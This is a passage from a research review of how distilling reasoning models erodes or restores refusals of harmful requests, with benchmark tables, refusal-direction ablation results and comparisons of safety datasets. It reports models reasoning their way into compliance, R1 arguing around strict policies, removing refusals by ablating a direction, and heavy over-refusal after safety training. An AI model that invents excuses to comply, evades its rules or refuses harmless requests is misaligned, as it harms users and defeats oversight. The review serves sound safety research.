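| Llama 3B | Start | 2.98% | 7.25% | 26.72% | 12.18% |
| | Plain | 3.07% | 6.00% | 27.36% | 29.81% |
| | Chat | 4.99% | 8.75% | 30.86% | 39.75% |
| Gemma 2B | Start | 0.00% | 1.50% | 16.04% | 11.56% |
| | Plain | 0.00% | 1.50% | 19.18% | 14.25% |
| | Chat | 4.00% | 6.50% | 51.36% | 19.56% |
| Qwen 3B | Start | 0.00% | 2.75% | 36.29% | 17.69% |
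| | Plain | 1.06% | 3.25% | 34.93% | 17.81% |
| | Chat | 5.87% | 11.00% | 40.99% | 30.81% |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe on every test. In the plain format, 11 of the 12 rates stayed within about 3 points of their starting values. The exception was Llama's HarmBench score.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the chat markers are closely tied to the model's refusals. Training the student thousands of times to give a helpful answer after those markers could weaken that link. If so, training in the plain format should weaken refusals in the plain format, and their other tests show that it does. When they removed the markers from SORRY-Bench, the attack success rate was 19.9% for the original Gemma, 41.0% for the student trained in the plain format and 71.5% for the one trained in the chat format. For Qwen, the student trained in the plain format had the highest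 rate of the three, 57.7%. An ordinary chat user would therefore not see some of the loss caused by plain training, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose the format.

The students trained in the plain format also learned less. Llama's score for how closely its answers matched reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8 in the plain format and to 29.0 in the chat format. Budathoki and colleagues argue that weaker learning can't explain why the plain-format students were safer, because the plain-format Llama student was both less useful and less safe on HarmBench than the chat-format control. Their argument depends on that HarmBench score, which is the only plain-format score that doesn't fit the pattern of better safety.

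The researchers also gave the teacher and the student different formats for the same example:

| Student format | Teacher format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 27.36% | 29.81% | 19.18% | 14.25% |
| Plain | Chat | 26.36% | 11.44% | 16.90% | 12.50% |
| Chat | Plain | 28.33% | 13.44% | 18.33% | 12.75% |
| Chat | Chat | 30.86% | 39.75% | 51.36% | 19.56% |

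Using the chat format for the student alone raised the rates by only 1 to 2 points over the starting checkpoints. The large losses appeared only when the teacher and student both used the chat format, except for Llama's 29.81% on HarmBench, where both used the plain format. The table therefore supports a different reading from the paper's conclusion that the student's format is the main cause.

The third row is also odd because those students still trained on Dolly's reference answers in the chat format, which counted for half of the loss. Training on the same answers in the same format without a teacher raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2%, compared with 18.3% when a teacher read the plain format. Either the teacher's probabilities prevented most of the damage, or the mismatch stopped the student from learning much. Usefulness scores for these students would help distinguish the two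 explanations, but the researchers don't give any.

### How much of the damage comes from distillation

In the chat format, the controls, which trained without a teacher, usually lost about as much safety as the distilled students:

| Model | SORRY-Bench, control | SORRY-Bench, student | HarmBench, control | HarmBench, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 28.71% | 30.86% | 22.50% | 39.75% |
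| Gemma 2B | 53.18% | 51.36% | 13.25% | 19.56% |
| Qwen 3B | 41.67% | 40.99% | 31.94% | 30.81% |

Only the Llama and Gemma results on HarmBench show a clear drop in refusal from distillation beyond that in the controls, and most of the Llama gap disappears with other loss functions. On AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the students and controls differ by about 2 points or less, if some of the published control figures are fractions rather than percentages. For example, Llama's AdvBench control is listed as 0.04, presumably meaning 4%, beside a student score of 4.99.

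Two other results in the study may also be unreliable. The plain Llama student's 29.81% on HarmBench is probably a fluke. The same student scored about 12.5% with either of the other loss functions, and 11.4% with a chat-format teacher. Replacing half of the plain examples with chat examples lowered its rate to 23.1%, although chat examples did more harm everywhere else. Retraining that student with a different random seed would test this. Gemma's plain-format control has a SORRY-Bench rate of 28.71% in one table and 17.80% in another. The higher number matches the rate for Llama's chat-format control, so it may be a copying error.

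Most of the damage in this study thus comes from fine-tuning on harmless chats, with or without a teacher. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show that learning from a teacher's outputs can even preserve refusals. They trained Mistral and Llama on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, using each model as it was before this training as its own teacher. Alongside each task, the model learned to match the teacher's output scores on 500 other prompts, 350 of them harmful requests paired with refusals.

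In a control with the same batches and number of updates but without this extra signal, attack success rates rose from 52.1% to 71.2% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 41.7% for Llama. With the signal, they ended at 46.7% and 4.9%. The students kept the originals' behavior, including their faults, so Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. The teacher's signal covered harmful prompts here, whereas it covered only ordinary instructions in Budathoki and colleagues' study.

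### The refusal direction

Some researchers have looked for the cause in a single pattern of internal activity. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To find the refusal direction, researchers average the activations over a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

r = mean(activations on harmful prompts) − mean(activations on harmless prompts)

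Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite earlier work on 13 open models in which removing this direction nearly eliminated refusals, and adding it caused them.

Budathoki and colleagues measured how far distillation turned the direction. A cosine similarity of 1 means it did not turn, and 0 means it turned by 90 degrees. They also measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction. A smaller gap means the model separates them less clearly.

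| Student | Cosine, plain | Cosine, chat | Gap: start → plain | Gap: start → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.99 | 0.53 | 369 → 356 | 369 → 176 |
| Llama | 0.97 | 0.75 | 20.4 → 20.9 | 20.4 → 18.5 |
| Qwen | 0.99 | 0.54 | 118 → 111 | 118 → 83 |

The chat format, which did more damage to safety, also turned the direction much further, by about 58 degrees in Gemma. But across models, the size of the turn doesn't match the damage well. Llama's direction changed least, yet Llama had the largest increase on HarmBench. Also, the harmless prompts came from Dolly, the students' training data, so some of the shift may reflect familiarity with those prompts and have little to do with refusal.

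Budathoki and colleagues then changed the direction deliberately and tested the students on 40 harmful prompts. Removing the direction from the chat-format students raised the attack success rate from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. Llama's rate fell, but only because nine of its answers became repetitive or went off topic. Adding the original direction to the plain-format students lowered the rate in all three families.

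These tests show that the direction affects refusal, but not that its rotation caused the loss of refusal. The chat-format students still depended on their altered direction, since removing it made two of them much less safe. A more useful test would be to restore the original direction in those students and check whether their refusals came back.

Some evidence also counts against using rotation to measure lost safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared training on the three tasks alone with adding the 500 extra prompts, either by matching the original model's scores or by training directly on written refusals and helpful answers.

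| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, cosine | Llama, attack success | Llama, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 52.1% | 1.00 | 5.8% | 1.00 |
| Tasks alone | 69.6% | 0.74 | 38.3% | 0.89 |
| Tasks and the original's scores | 46.7% | 0.98 | 4.9% | 0.995 |
| Tasks and written answers | 1.0% | 0.72 | 1.2% | 0.83 |

Training on written refusals turned the direction slightly more than training on the tasks alone, yet it produced the safest models. In Llama, removing the new direction then eliminated only 6% of refusals, so most of the refusal behavior no longer depended on it. (The low attack rates had a price, because Mistral went from refusing 13% of harmless but alarming requests to refusing 66%.)

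The refusal direction also shifts in training that doesn't involve distillation. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found this shift during ordinary instruction training in three models, mostly early on and most consistently in the layers nearest the output. Its suggestion that the shift contributes to lost safety is explicitly a guess. Like the KL divergence in Kini and colleagues' audit, the shift shows that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe.

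### Refusals that depend on the opening sentence

None of this accounts for the reasoning trace. An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying with its first word, but a reasoning model writes a trace first, and any point in that trace could determine whether it refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four models on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts: the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B models distilled from R1, Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers generated five traces per prompt and five final answers per trace, then scored how fully each answer complied, from 0 to 1.

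If half of a prompt's reasoning traces always led to refusal and the other half always to full compliance, the prompt's scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the scores for any one trace would not vary. The results leaned toward this pattern, since fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in all four models. Whether a model refuses therefore depends partly on the reasoning it happens to write.

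To find out when the outcome becomes settled, the researchers sampled 32 prompts for each model, the Llama student and GPT-OSS-20B, from those where nearly all the variation in outcome came from the trace. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each point. The Llama student's outcomes usually stopped varying early, often after one sentence, while GPT-OSS-20B's settled gradually over the whole trace.

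The wording of a response's first sentence could affect compliance even when its meaning barely changed. For one prompt, the researchers had the Llama student continue from two openings that meant almost the same thing. Over 15 attempts each, its average compliance score was 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after the other. The Qwen student scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same two openings. The students differed more on another opening, which scored 0.18 in Llama and 0.58 in Qwen.

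One explanation is that both students learned from R1 which openings tend to come before a refusal. A student copies finished traces and gets no reward for working out whether to refuse, so it may learn to write what looks like deliberation but contributes little to the decision. Both students began as base models, so this would also explain why they refuse at all. The evidence concerns how distilled refusals work and doesn't show how an instruction-tuned model loses the refusals it had.

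The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B is weaker evidence for this idea. That model is larger, and OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies in its traces, so either difference could explain why it decides more gradually. Testing the openings on R1 itself would show whether the pattern came from the teacher, but the researchers didn't do this.

The refusal direction is also less closely tied to refusal in these models. Removing it increased harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

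### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

A model can also recognize a request as harmful and then reason its way to complying. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in models trained on harmless mathematics, science and code. The user does nothing to trick the model. In its reasoning trace, the model invents an innocent interpretation of the request or some other excuse for helping.

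On 313 harmful requests, the attack success rate was below 5% for the models before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% afterwards. Any answer with even one useful detail counted as a successful attack. The most reliable comparison is between s1.1 and the Qwen2.5-Instruct models it was trained from. The study also compares R1's Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students with what it calls their base models, but those models' low attack success rates suggest that they had safety training, which the students' actual starting checkpoints never had.

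The reasoning models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked three of them whether each request was safe, they correctly classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases where a model justified complying in its reasoning, the trace had already identified the request as harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach did not find the phrases typical of these justifications in s1.1's training data, so the model does not seem to have copied them from R1's solutions.

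Two experiments test whether the excuses matter. In the first experiment, Yong and Bach took 102 hand-checked cases and regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until it no longer contained one, leaving the earlier text unchanged. They then compared how the original and replacement sentences affected internal measures of the model's readiness to comply and of how harmful the request seemed to it. The original sentences raised readiness to comply by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. In the second, they strengthened the activations associated with harmfulness just after the excuse, and refusals became more common.

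The evidence linking the excuse to the final answer is still incomplete. The first experiment measured internal activity but not whether the final answer became safer. The second changed the answers by making requests seem more harmful, which might cause a refusal even without an excuse in the trace.

Excuses also explain only about 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. Before s1.1-7B started its trace, its internal readiness to comply was already much higher than its starting checkpoint's. After Yong and Bach retrained the model with a few safety examples, about 37% of its safe responses still had an excuse in the trace. Excuses seem to do the most harm when training has already made a model more willing to comply.

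### Weighing the explanations

The best causal evidence supports the simplest explanation, that refusal is left unprotected when training ignores harmful requests and can be preserved when training covers them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's control had the same batches and number of updates as the model that kept its refusals. The only difference was that the control did not learn from the extra prompts. The format experiment is also a controlled comparison, but it covers only one dataset of everyday instructions, and its largest effects appear only when both models use the chat format.

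The reasoning trace contributes to the loss of refusals, but how much it contributes varies by model. If excuses in the trace caused the whole loss, skipping the trace should restore a model's refusals. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, skipping it recovered about 87% of what OpenThinker-32B had lost on direct requests, but only about a third of what s1.1-32B had lost. Even those figures may overstate the role of excuses, because answering immediately also returns a model to the setting where it originally learned to refuse.

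Of the possible causes of weakened refusal, the evidence is weakest for a change in the refusal direction. Researchers can change how often a model refuses by manipulating this direction, but they haven't shown that distillation weakens refusal by rotating it. Training on refusals rotates it just as far as distillation does.

These explanations can all be partly right. Training on harmless examples could make a model more willing to comply, especially in the format it trains on, and a long reasoning trace would then give it more chances to find a reason to do so. None of these studies tested this combined explanation on the Llama 70B model distilled from R1, the only one of DeepSeek's six distilled models that had been trained to refuse before distillation.

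## What happens when safety examples are added to distillation

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept two models' refusals almost intact by adding a few hundred harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to their training data. This suggests that distilled models refuse too little mainly because their training data lacks refusals, and that adding some should fix the problem. Several groups have tried this with 100 to 28,000 examples. Most of their models became safer, but one group's student models became easier to jailbreak.

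### Political refusals

R1 avoids many subjects that the Chinese government censors, which gives a natural test of whether students pick up a teacher's refusals. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors but that three other models treat as harmless. R1 usually skips its reasoning and gives a stock pro-government answer, but occasionally refuses outright. Its six distilled students each censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions.

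The students were probably trained on very few censored answers. DeepSeek generated their training data before R1's last round of training, and R1 may have learned to censor only in that round. DeepSeek's prompts may also have rarely been about Chinese politics. Most of the students' few refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Naseh and colleagues think some censored answers on that subject may have ended up in the data.

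To test what happens when a student model sees censored answers, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of DeepSeek-R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 10 of these answers, the model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When they replaced the 10 stock answers with a single refusal sentence, it censored 98.5%. Scores on mathematics and science tests changed little.

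A student model readily copies refusals from its training text, even when they make up only 1% of the examples, but it doesn't copy them precisely. The model also censored more questions on other sensitive subjects and began to skip its reasoning on some ordinary science questions.

### Safety traces written by R1

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observed that R1 often flags the risks of a harmful request in its reasoning trace and then complies anyway. They concluded that R1 could generate good safety examples if given instructions. They gathered requests with plainly unacceptable aims from two public datasets and prompted R1 to refuse clearly if it detected an obvious legal or ethical problem. After discarding every response without an explicit refusal, they had 10,000 responses to direct requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned five models distilled from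 R1 for one pass through these responses.

They had also tried giving R1 written safety policies, but R1 sometimes argued its way around a strict rule by placing the request in a more lenient category. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, did use policies, and relied on heavy filtering to remove bad results:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961.
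2. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, each with its own policy.
3. R1 received each request with the relevant policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer.
4. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 scored 10 on all three.
5. The researchers removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

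They trained the same five students on this set for five passes. In the table below, the harm scores come from StrongREJECT and range from 0 to 1. PAIR is a jailbreak method in which another language model keeps rewording the request. The safety rates are averages over four tests.

| Student | RealSafe-R1: harm score, direct | RealSafe-R1: harm score, PAIR | STAR-1: safety rate | Instruction-tuned model's safety rate |
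|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 35.8% → 90.3% | 81.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 45.4% → 93.3% | 80.7% |
| Llama 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 55.7% → 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 64.5% → 95.6% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 68.4% → 96.1% | 88.0% |

These five students began as base models, so the training gave them safety behavior they had never had. After only 1,000 examples, they had higher safety rates than instruction-tuned models of the same size, which had received safety training from their makers. Small distilled models can therefore learn to refuse, as the further training in the Chinese-language study also suggested.

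The quality of the examples seems to matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples with reasoning traces. The 7B student reached a safety rate of 93.3% with STAR-1, compared with 67.1% with 1,000 SafeChain examples and 70.6% with all 40,000. It reached 83.9% with 1,000 lower-scoring examples from STAR-1's pipeline. This last comparison is fairer because SafeChain also includes harmless requests, so 1,000 of its examples contain fewer refusals.

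The students also became safer when the STAR-1 examples included reasoning traces. The 1.5B student's safety rate was 90.3% after training with the traces and 54.1% without them, and the 8B student's was 94.6% with them and 89.5% without. Ordinary instruction-tuned models, which don't normally write out their reasoning, did better without the traces. Llama 8B reached 97.7% when trained on the answers alone and 91.4% when trained on the traces as well.

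Neither dataset did much damage to reasoning. STAR-1 changed the students' average scores by between −3.0 and +1.3 points. For RealSafe-R1, the average over mathematics, science and code changed by between −1.9 and +1.2 points. (The paper's own averages look slightly better because they include a test of truthfulness, on which every student improved.)

Over-refusal was a much bigger cost. These are the shares of XSTest questions that the RealSafe-R1 models fully refused:

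| Student | Harmless questions | Unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 18.0% → 72.0% | 35.5% → 85.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 8.4% → 88.8% | 35.5% → 98.0% |
| Llama 8B | 6.8% → 35.6% | 24.5% → 87.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 4.8% → 23.6% | 24.5% → 87.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.8% → 18.8% | 26.5% → 81.0% |

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase "slight", which is hard to reconcile with a 7B model that refuses nearly nine in ten harmless questions. All 15,000 of their examples end in a refusal, so the training does not discourage a student model from refusing anything that sounds alarming.

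STAR-1 also caused over-refusal, though to a lesser degree. To reduce it, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, and R1 answered them. With up to 915 of these examples added, two student models handled an average of 78.1% of XSTest's harmless questions without over-refusing, up from 68.9%, but their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Traces written by the student

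In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used no teacher. They had the student model write its own safety examples, on the theory that training on another model's text would change the student's normal way of writing more than necessary.

The argument uses KL divergence. Let p be the student's distribution over responses to a prompt, and let α be the share of those responses that a safety filter accepts. Let p⁺ be the student's distribution over the accepted responses alone. For any source r that produces only acceptable responses,

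KL(r ‖ p) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

If the filter accepts 20% of the student's responses, the first term is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, whoever writes the examples. The second term is zero only if the examples have the same distribution as the student's own accepted responses. Examples from a teacher therefore usually require a larger change than the student's own accepted responses do.

A student that rarely refuses produces few acceptable responses to harmful requests. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the student handles safely half the time passes this test about 3% of the time, so most of the training goes to prompts the student already handles well. This method did not improve Qwen3-8B.

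ThinkSafe instead adds an instruction to each harmful request, stating that the request is harmful and the student should refuse. A separate model, Llama Guard, removes the student's unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest without the instruction. It also trains on its own responses to harmless requests. The instruction changes how the student writes, so the second term is no longer exactly zero for harmful requests, and the theory favors ThinkSafe only if this change is small enough.

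The next table compares it with STAR-1 on three models distilled from R1. The safety score averages the rate of harmful responses on three tests with the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions, so lower is better. The reasoning score averages four tests.

| Student | Safety score: start | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Reasoning: start | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 50.2 | 47.7 | 42.2 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
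| Qwen 7B | 43.7 | 38.0 | 29.5 | 69.2 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama 8B | 39.1 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe preserved reasoning better in all three students and caused almost no over-refusal. It worked even better on Qwen3-8B, whose safety score fell from 19.6 to 4.5 (lower is safer).

STAR-1 looks much weaker here than in its own paper. On StrongREJECT, the 1.5B student gave harmful responses 77% of the time after STAR-1 training, while Wang and colleagues reported about 7%. The two papers agree closely on that student before training, so differences in testing are unlikely to explain the gap. The most likely cause is that Lee, Park and colleagues trained every model with LoRA, while Wang and colleagues updated all the weights. The table therefore doesn't show that a student's own traces make it safer than R1's traces can.

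In a more direct test, two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1's 1.5B student, each wrote safety traces and then trained on the other's. The R1 student's safety score rose by 14.3 points, compared with 8 points when it trained on its own traces, but its reasoning got worse. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score dropped by 22.6 points after it trained on the R1 student's traces.

The R1 student was the weaker reasoner of the two, so some loss was to be expected. But Qwen3-1.7B fell to about 42, well below the R1 student's own 53.8, so copying a weaker model's reasoning can't fully explain the drop. The mismatch between the two models' ways of reasoning probably contributed. R1's own students had learned to reason from R1, which may be why R1's safety traces lowered their scores so little.

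Lee, Park and colleagues assume that the student can still recognize harm because of earlier safety training, and they warn that the method may not work on models that never had any. The three R1 students in the table are a partial test of this because they started from base models. ThinkSafe helped all three, but it helped the smallest least.

### A teacher that refuses everything

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. The teacher was a copy of the student with the refusal direction added to its activations at every token. This made it refuse almost anything, including 97% to 100% of 805 harmless requests, such as one for an easy way to clean a showerhead.

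A full copy of this teacher would be useless, so the researchers restricted what the student could learn from it. The student trained on only 100 prompts, all harmful, so it never saw the teacher refuse a harmless one. The loss also covered only a set S of 50 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary:

L = Σ student(v) × ln[student(v) / teacher(v)], summed over the tokens v in S

To choose the 50 tokens, the researchers had the teacher refuse harmless requests and counted which tokens it favored most strongly compared with the unmodified model. When they counted only the first token of each refusal, the list contained openings such as "Sorry". Counting the first several tokens added words that give a reason for refusing, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

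The method was tested on four instruction-tuned student models. After training, they refused 1.2% to 4.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before, so they had not picked up the teacher's over-refusal. The average attack success rate over seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.3% to 4.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, but barely changed for Llama-3-8B. All four models were fairly safe to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

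The harmless requests were ordinary and lacked the alarming vocabulary of XSTest, so this is a fairly easy test of over-refusal. How much ability a model loses also depends on how it generates text. When the models always chose the most likely token, no model's average score fell by more than a point. With more random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's average fell by 4.5 points, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 35.4% to 23.8%.

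The method is also sensitive to the choice of tokens. When the researchers picked them using text from the unmodified Llama-3-8B, the list filled with line breaks, and the attack success rate on one test rose from 1% to 75%. They also note that the starting model must already be able to refuse. They did not test SafeSteer on R1's students, whose refusals depend less reliably on the refusal direction.

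### Safe answers that made students less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used far more data and got the opposite result. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on its answers. They then tested these students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. o1-mini itself complied with 3.1% of these. The last column of the table shows a second experiment, in which the students were trained only on o1-mini's simple refusals.

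| Student | Attack success rate: start | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became less safe after training on the full set, though Llama's change could be due to chance. The other two also became less safe when the researchers repeated the training. Three larger models got worse too, by 0.9 to 8.4 points, so small size isn't the cause. LoRA isn't the cause either, because training all of Gemma's weights reduced its safety almost as much.

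Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that many of o1-mini's answers weren't plain refusals. A model judge classed 57% as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which are safe but engage with a sensitive subject, for example by discussing a controversial historical event or handling a role-play carefully. A student model may learn from these to engage with such prompts without learning where o1-mini stops.

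The second experiment supports this explanation. Without the boundary answers, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma's increase in unsafe behavior shrank by more than half. But removing those answers also cut the training set by roughly two fifths. Training on a random subset of the same size would show how much of the improvement came from using less data. The researchers also didn't measure over-refusal, and a student trained only on simple refusals could easily start refusing harmless requests.

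The paper's second explanation is that the students magnified small weaknesses in o1-mini. It gives little direct evidence for this. The 3.1% rate comes from the test prompts, and the paper doesn't report how many of o1-mini's training answers were harmful.

The third explanation, which they consider the most important, is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning. As evidence, they cite the students' loss of 5 to 8 points on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. But the students lost about as much when trained only on simple refusals, and two of them became safer in that experiment, so whatever lowered their mathematics scores evidently doesn't always weaken refusals.

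OpenAI also hides o1-mini's reasoning, so the students trained only on its final answers. Those answers show which prompts o1-mini refused and which it answered carefully, but not why. STAR-1's examples, by contrast, include the policy and the reasoning that applies it. Nobody has tested whether adding reasoning to the boundary answers would make them safe to train on.

### Accurate answers with harmful explanations

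A student can also learn a teacher's conclusions without learning to explain them as carefully. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge whether a question about demographic groups requires recognizing a real difference between them. For example, a Catholic diocese may favor Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, but a company shouldn't consider ethnicity when it hires a programmer. The researchers gave a DeepSeek model 4,800 questions with the correct judgments and had it write a short explanation of each, telling it not to repeat hateful content.

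The student's accuracy rose from 39.0% to about 68%, but its explanations were more harmful than the starting model's in 435 of 1,624 test cases (26.8%), for instance because they introduced a stereotype or overlooked a real harm. The teacher's explanations had the same kinds of problem on only 2.0% of prompts, so the student can't have copied most of these problems directly.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change because the starting model often refused or hedged, and such responses contain little that could be harmful. The explanations also weren't openly abusive. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the median score rose by 7%, but only from 0.000038 to 0.000041.

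Pan and colleagues then had the teacher write safer explanations for the flagged cases and trained the student further on these and the original data. The number of flagged cases fell to 119, with no loss of accuracy. However, the flagged cases came from the test set, so the repaired student had already trained on some of the prompts used to measure its improvement.

Asking the teacher for more cautious explanations from the start was less successful. It reduced the flagged cases to 182 before any repair, but accuracy on questions where groups should be treated alike fell from 71.6% to 59.6%. Correcting specific failures afterwards reduced the student's accuracy less than making all of its examples more cautious.

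### A theory of what the teacher can pass on

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, propose a mathematical model in which a teacher's ability to tell hazardous requests from ordinary ones limits how much safety it can pass on. The model assumes that every request is either ordinary or hazardous and that every response is either an answer or a refusal. If R is the chance of answering an ordinary request and S is the chance of refusing a hazardous one, then

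ln[R / (1 − R)] + ln[S / (1 − S)] = K

K measures how well a model distinguishes ordinary requests from hazardous ones. With K = 3.47, a model could answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of hazardous ones, or answer 95% and refuse 63%. At a given K, making the model more cautious raises S and lowers R, so both can improve only if K rises.

The equation is close to a definition, because any values of R and S give some value of K. The testable claim is that K stays constant when a developer changes only how cautious a model is. The researchers checked this against published data from a model with an adjustable refusal threshold and found that K stayed near 3.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16. This supports the trade-off within one model, but the data didn't come from a distillation experiment.

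The formula is still useful for interpreting the over-refusal in RealSafe-R1. Counting partial refusals as refusals, its XSTest results give these values of K:

| Student | K before | K after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 8B | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The two smallest students became far more cautious but no better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones. Their ability to do so declined slightly, but that could be chance. The three larger students became more cautious and also better at telling the questions apart. They therefore learned something about harm from the same 15,000 examples that mostly taught the smaller students to refuse.

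In the theory, distillation changes the student's K as follows:

K after = K before + B(ordinary) − B(hazardous), where B(x) = 2 artanh[m(x) × tanh γ]

Here m(x) is the teacher's chance of answering that kind of request minus its chance of refusing it, and γ is how strongly the teacher influences the student. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the teacher answers 95% of ordinary requests. The teacher then adds about 1.7 to the student's K if it refuses 90% of hazardous requests, but 0.7 if it refuses 40%.

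Du and colleagues also consider a chain in which each student becomes the next teacher. They assume that the teacher's influence is weak, that each new student starts with a fixed fraction less discrimination than its teacher, and that all students start equally cautious. K then either falls to zero, settles at a stable level, or stays above zero only if the first teacher's K was high enough. In the simplest case, where students start with no leaning toward answering or refusing, K stays above zero if γ is larger than the fraction lost in each generation. Nobody has tested these predictions on a real chain of models.

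The theory assumes that the teacher influences how the student responds to hazardous requests. This leaves out the most common reason for unsafe students, which is that they train only on mathematics and code and never learn how their teacher handles such requests. The theory also implies that any teacher that refuses more than half of hazardous requests makes its student safer, even a student that was already safer than the teacher. The results with o1-mini contradict this, because the teacher refused or safely handled almost every harmful prompt and Gemma still became four times as likely to comply.

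### Which safety examples work

Five projects trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, which allows a rough comparison of the side effects. The first three rows of the table are for the Llama model distilled from R1, and the last two are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tests differ between rows, so small differences in the results mean little. STAR-1's over-refusal figure comes from ThinkSafe's experiments.

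| Method | Who writes the safety examples | Number | Change in reasoning or general ability | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1 | R1, told to refuse | 15,000 | −0.8 points | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| STAR-1 | R1, given a policy | 1,000 | −1.1 points | 0.4% → 12.0% |
| ThinkSafe | The student, told to refuse | Filtered from SafeChain's prompts | −0.1 points | 0.4% → 1.6% |
| SafeSteer | The student, scored by an altered copy | 100 prompts | −0.5 points | 1.6% → 1.2% |
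| o1-mini's answers | o1-mini, with no special instructions | About 28,000 | −7.8 points | Not measured |

Neither the number of safety examples nor the safety of the teacher model predicts success. The largest set of examples did the most harm. R1 complies with many harmful requests but wrote effective safety examples when researchers told it to refuse, while unfiltered answers from o1-mini, a much safer model, weakened its students.

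The successful methods all give the student a clear signal to refuse harmful requests. RealSafe-R1, STAR-1 and ThinkSafe all filtered their examples, and SafeSteer's teacher refused nearly everything. There is fairly good evidence that this clarity matters. Two of the o1-mini students had ended up less safe than they started, but they became safer than they started when the researchers kept only simple refusals. STAR-1's best examples also worked better than its second-best. For reasoning models, the examples generally also need a reasoning trace.

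Preventing over-refusal takes more than adding safety examples. ThinkSafe also trained its students on harmless requests, and SafeSteer limited how much of the teacher's behavior the student could copy. RealSafe-R1 did neither and had the worst over-refusal of the four. The most direct evidence is STAR-1's experiment with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which also shows that training on them makes the model somewhat less safe.

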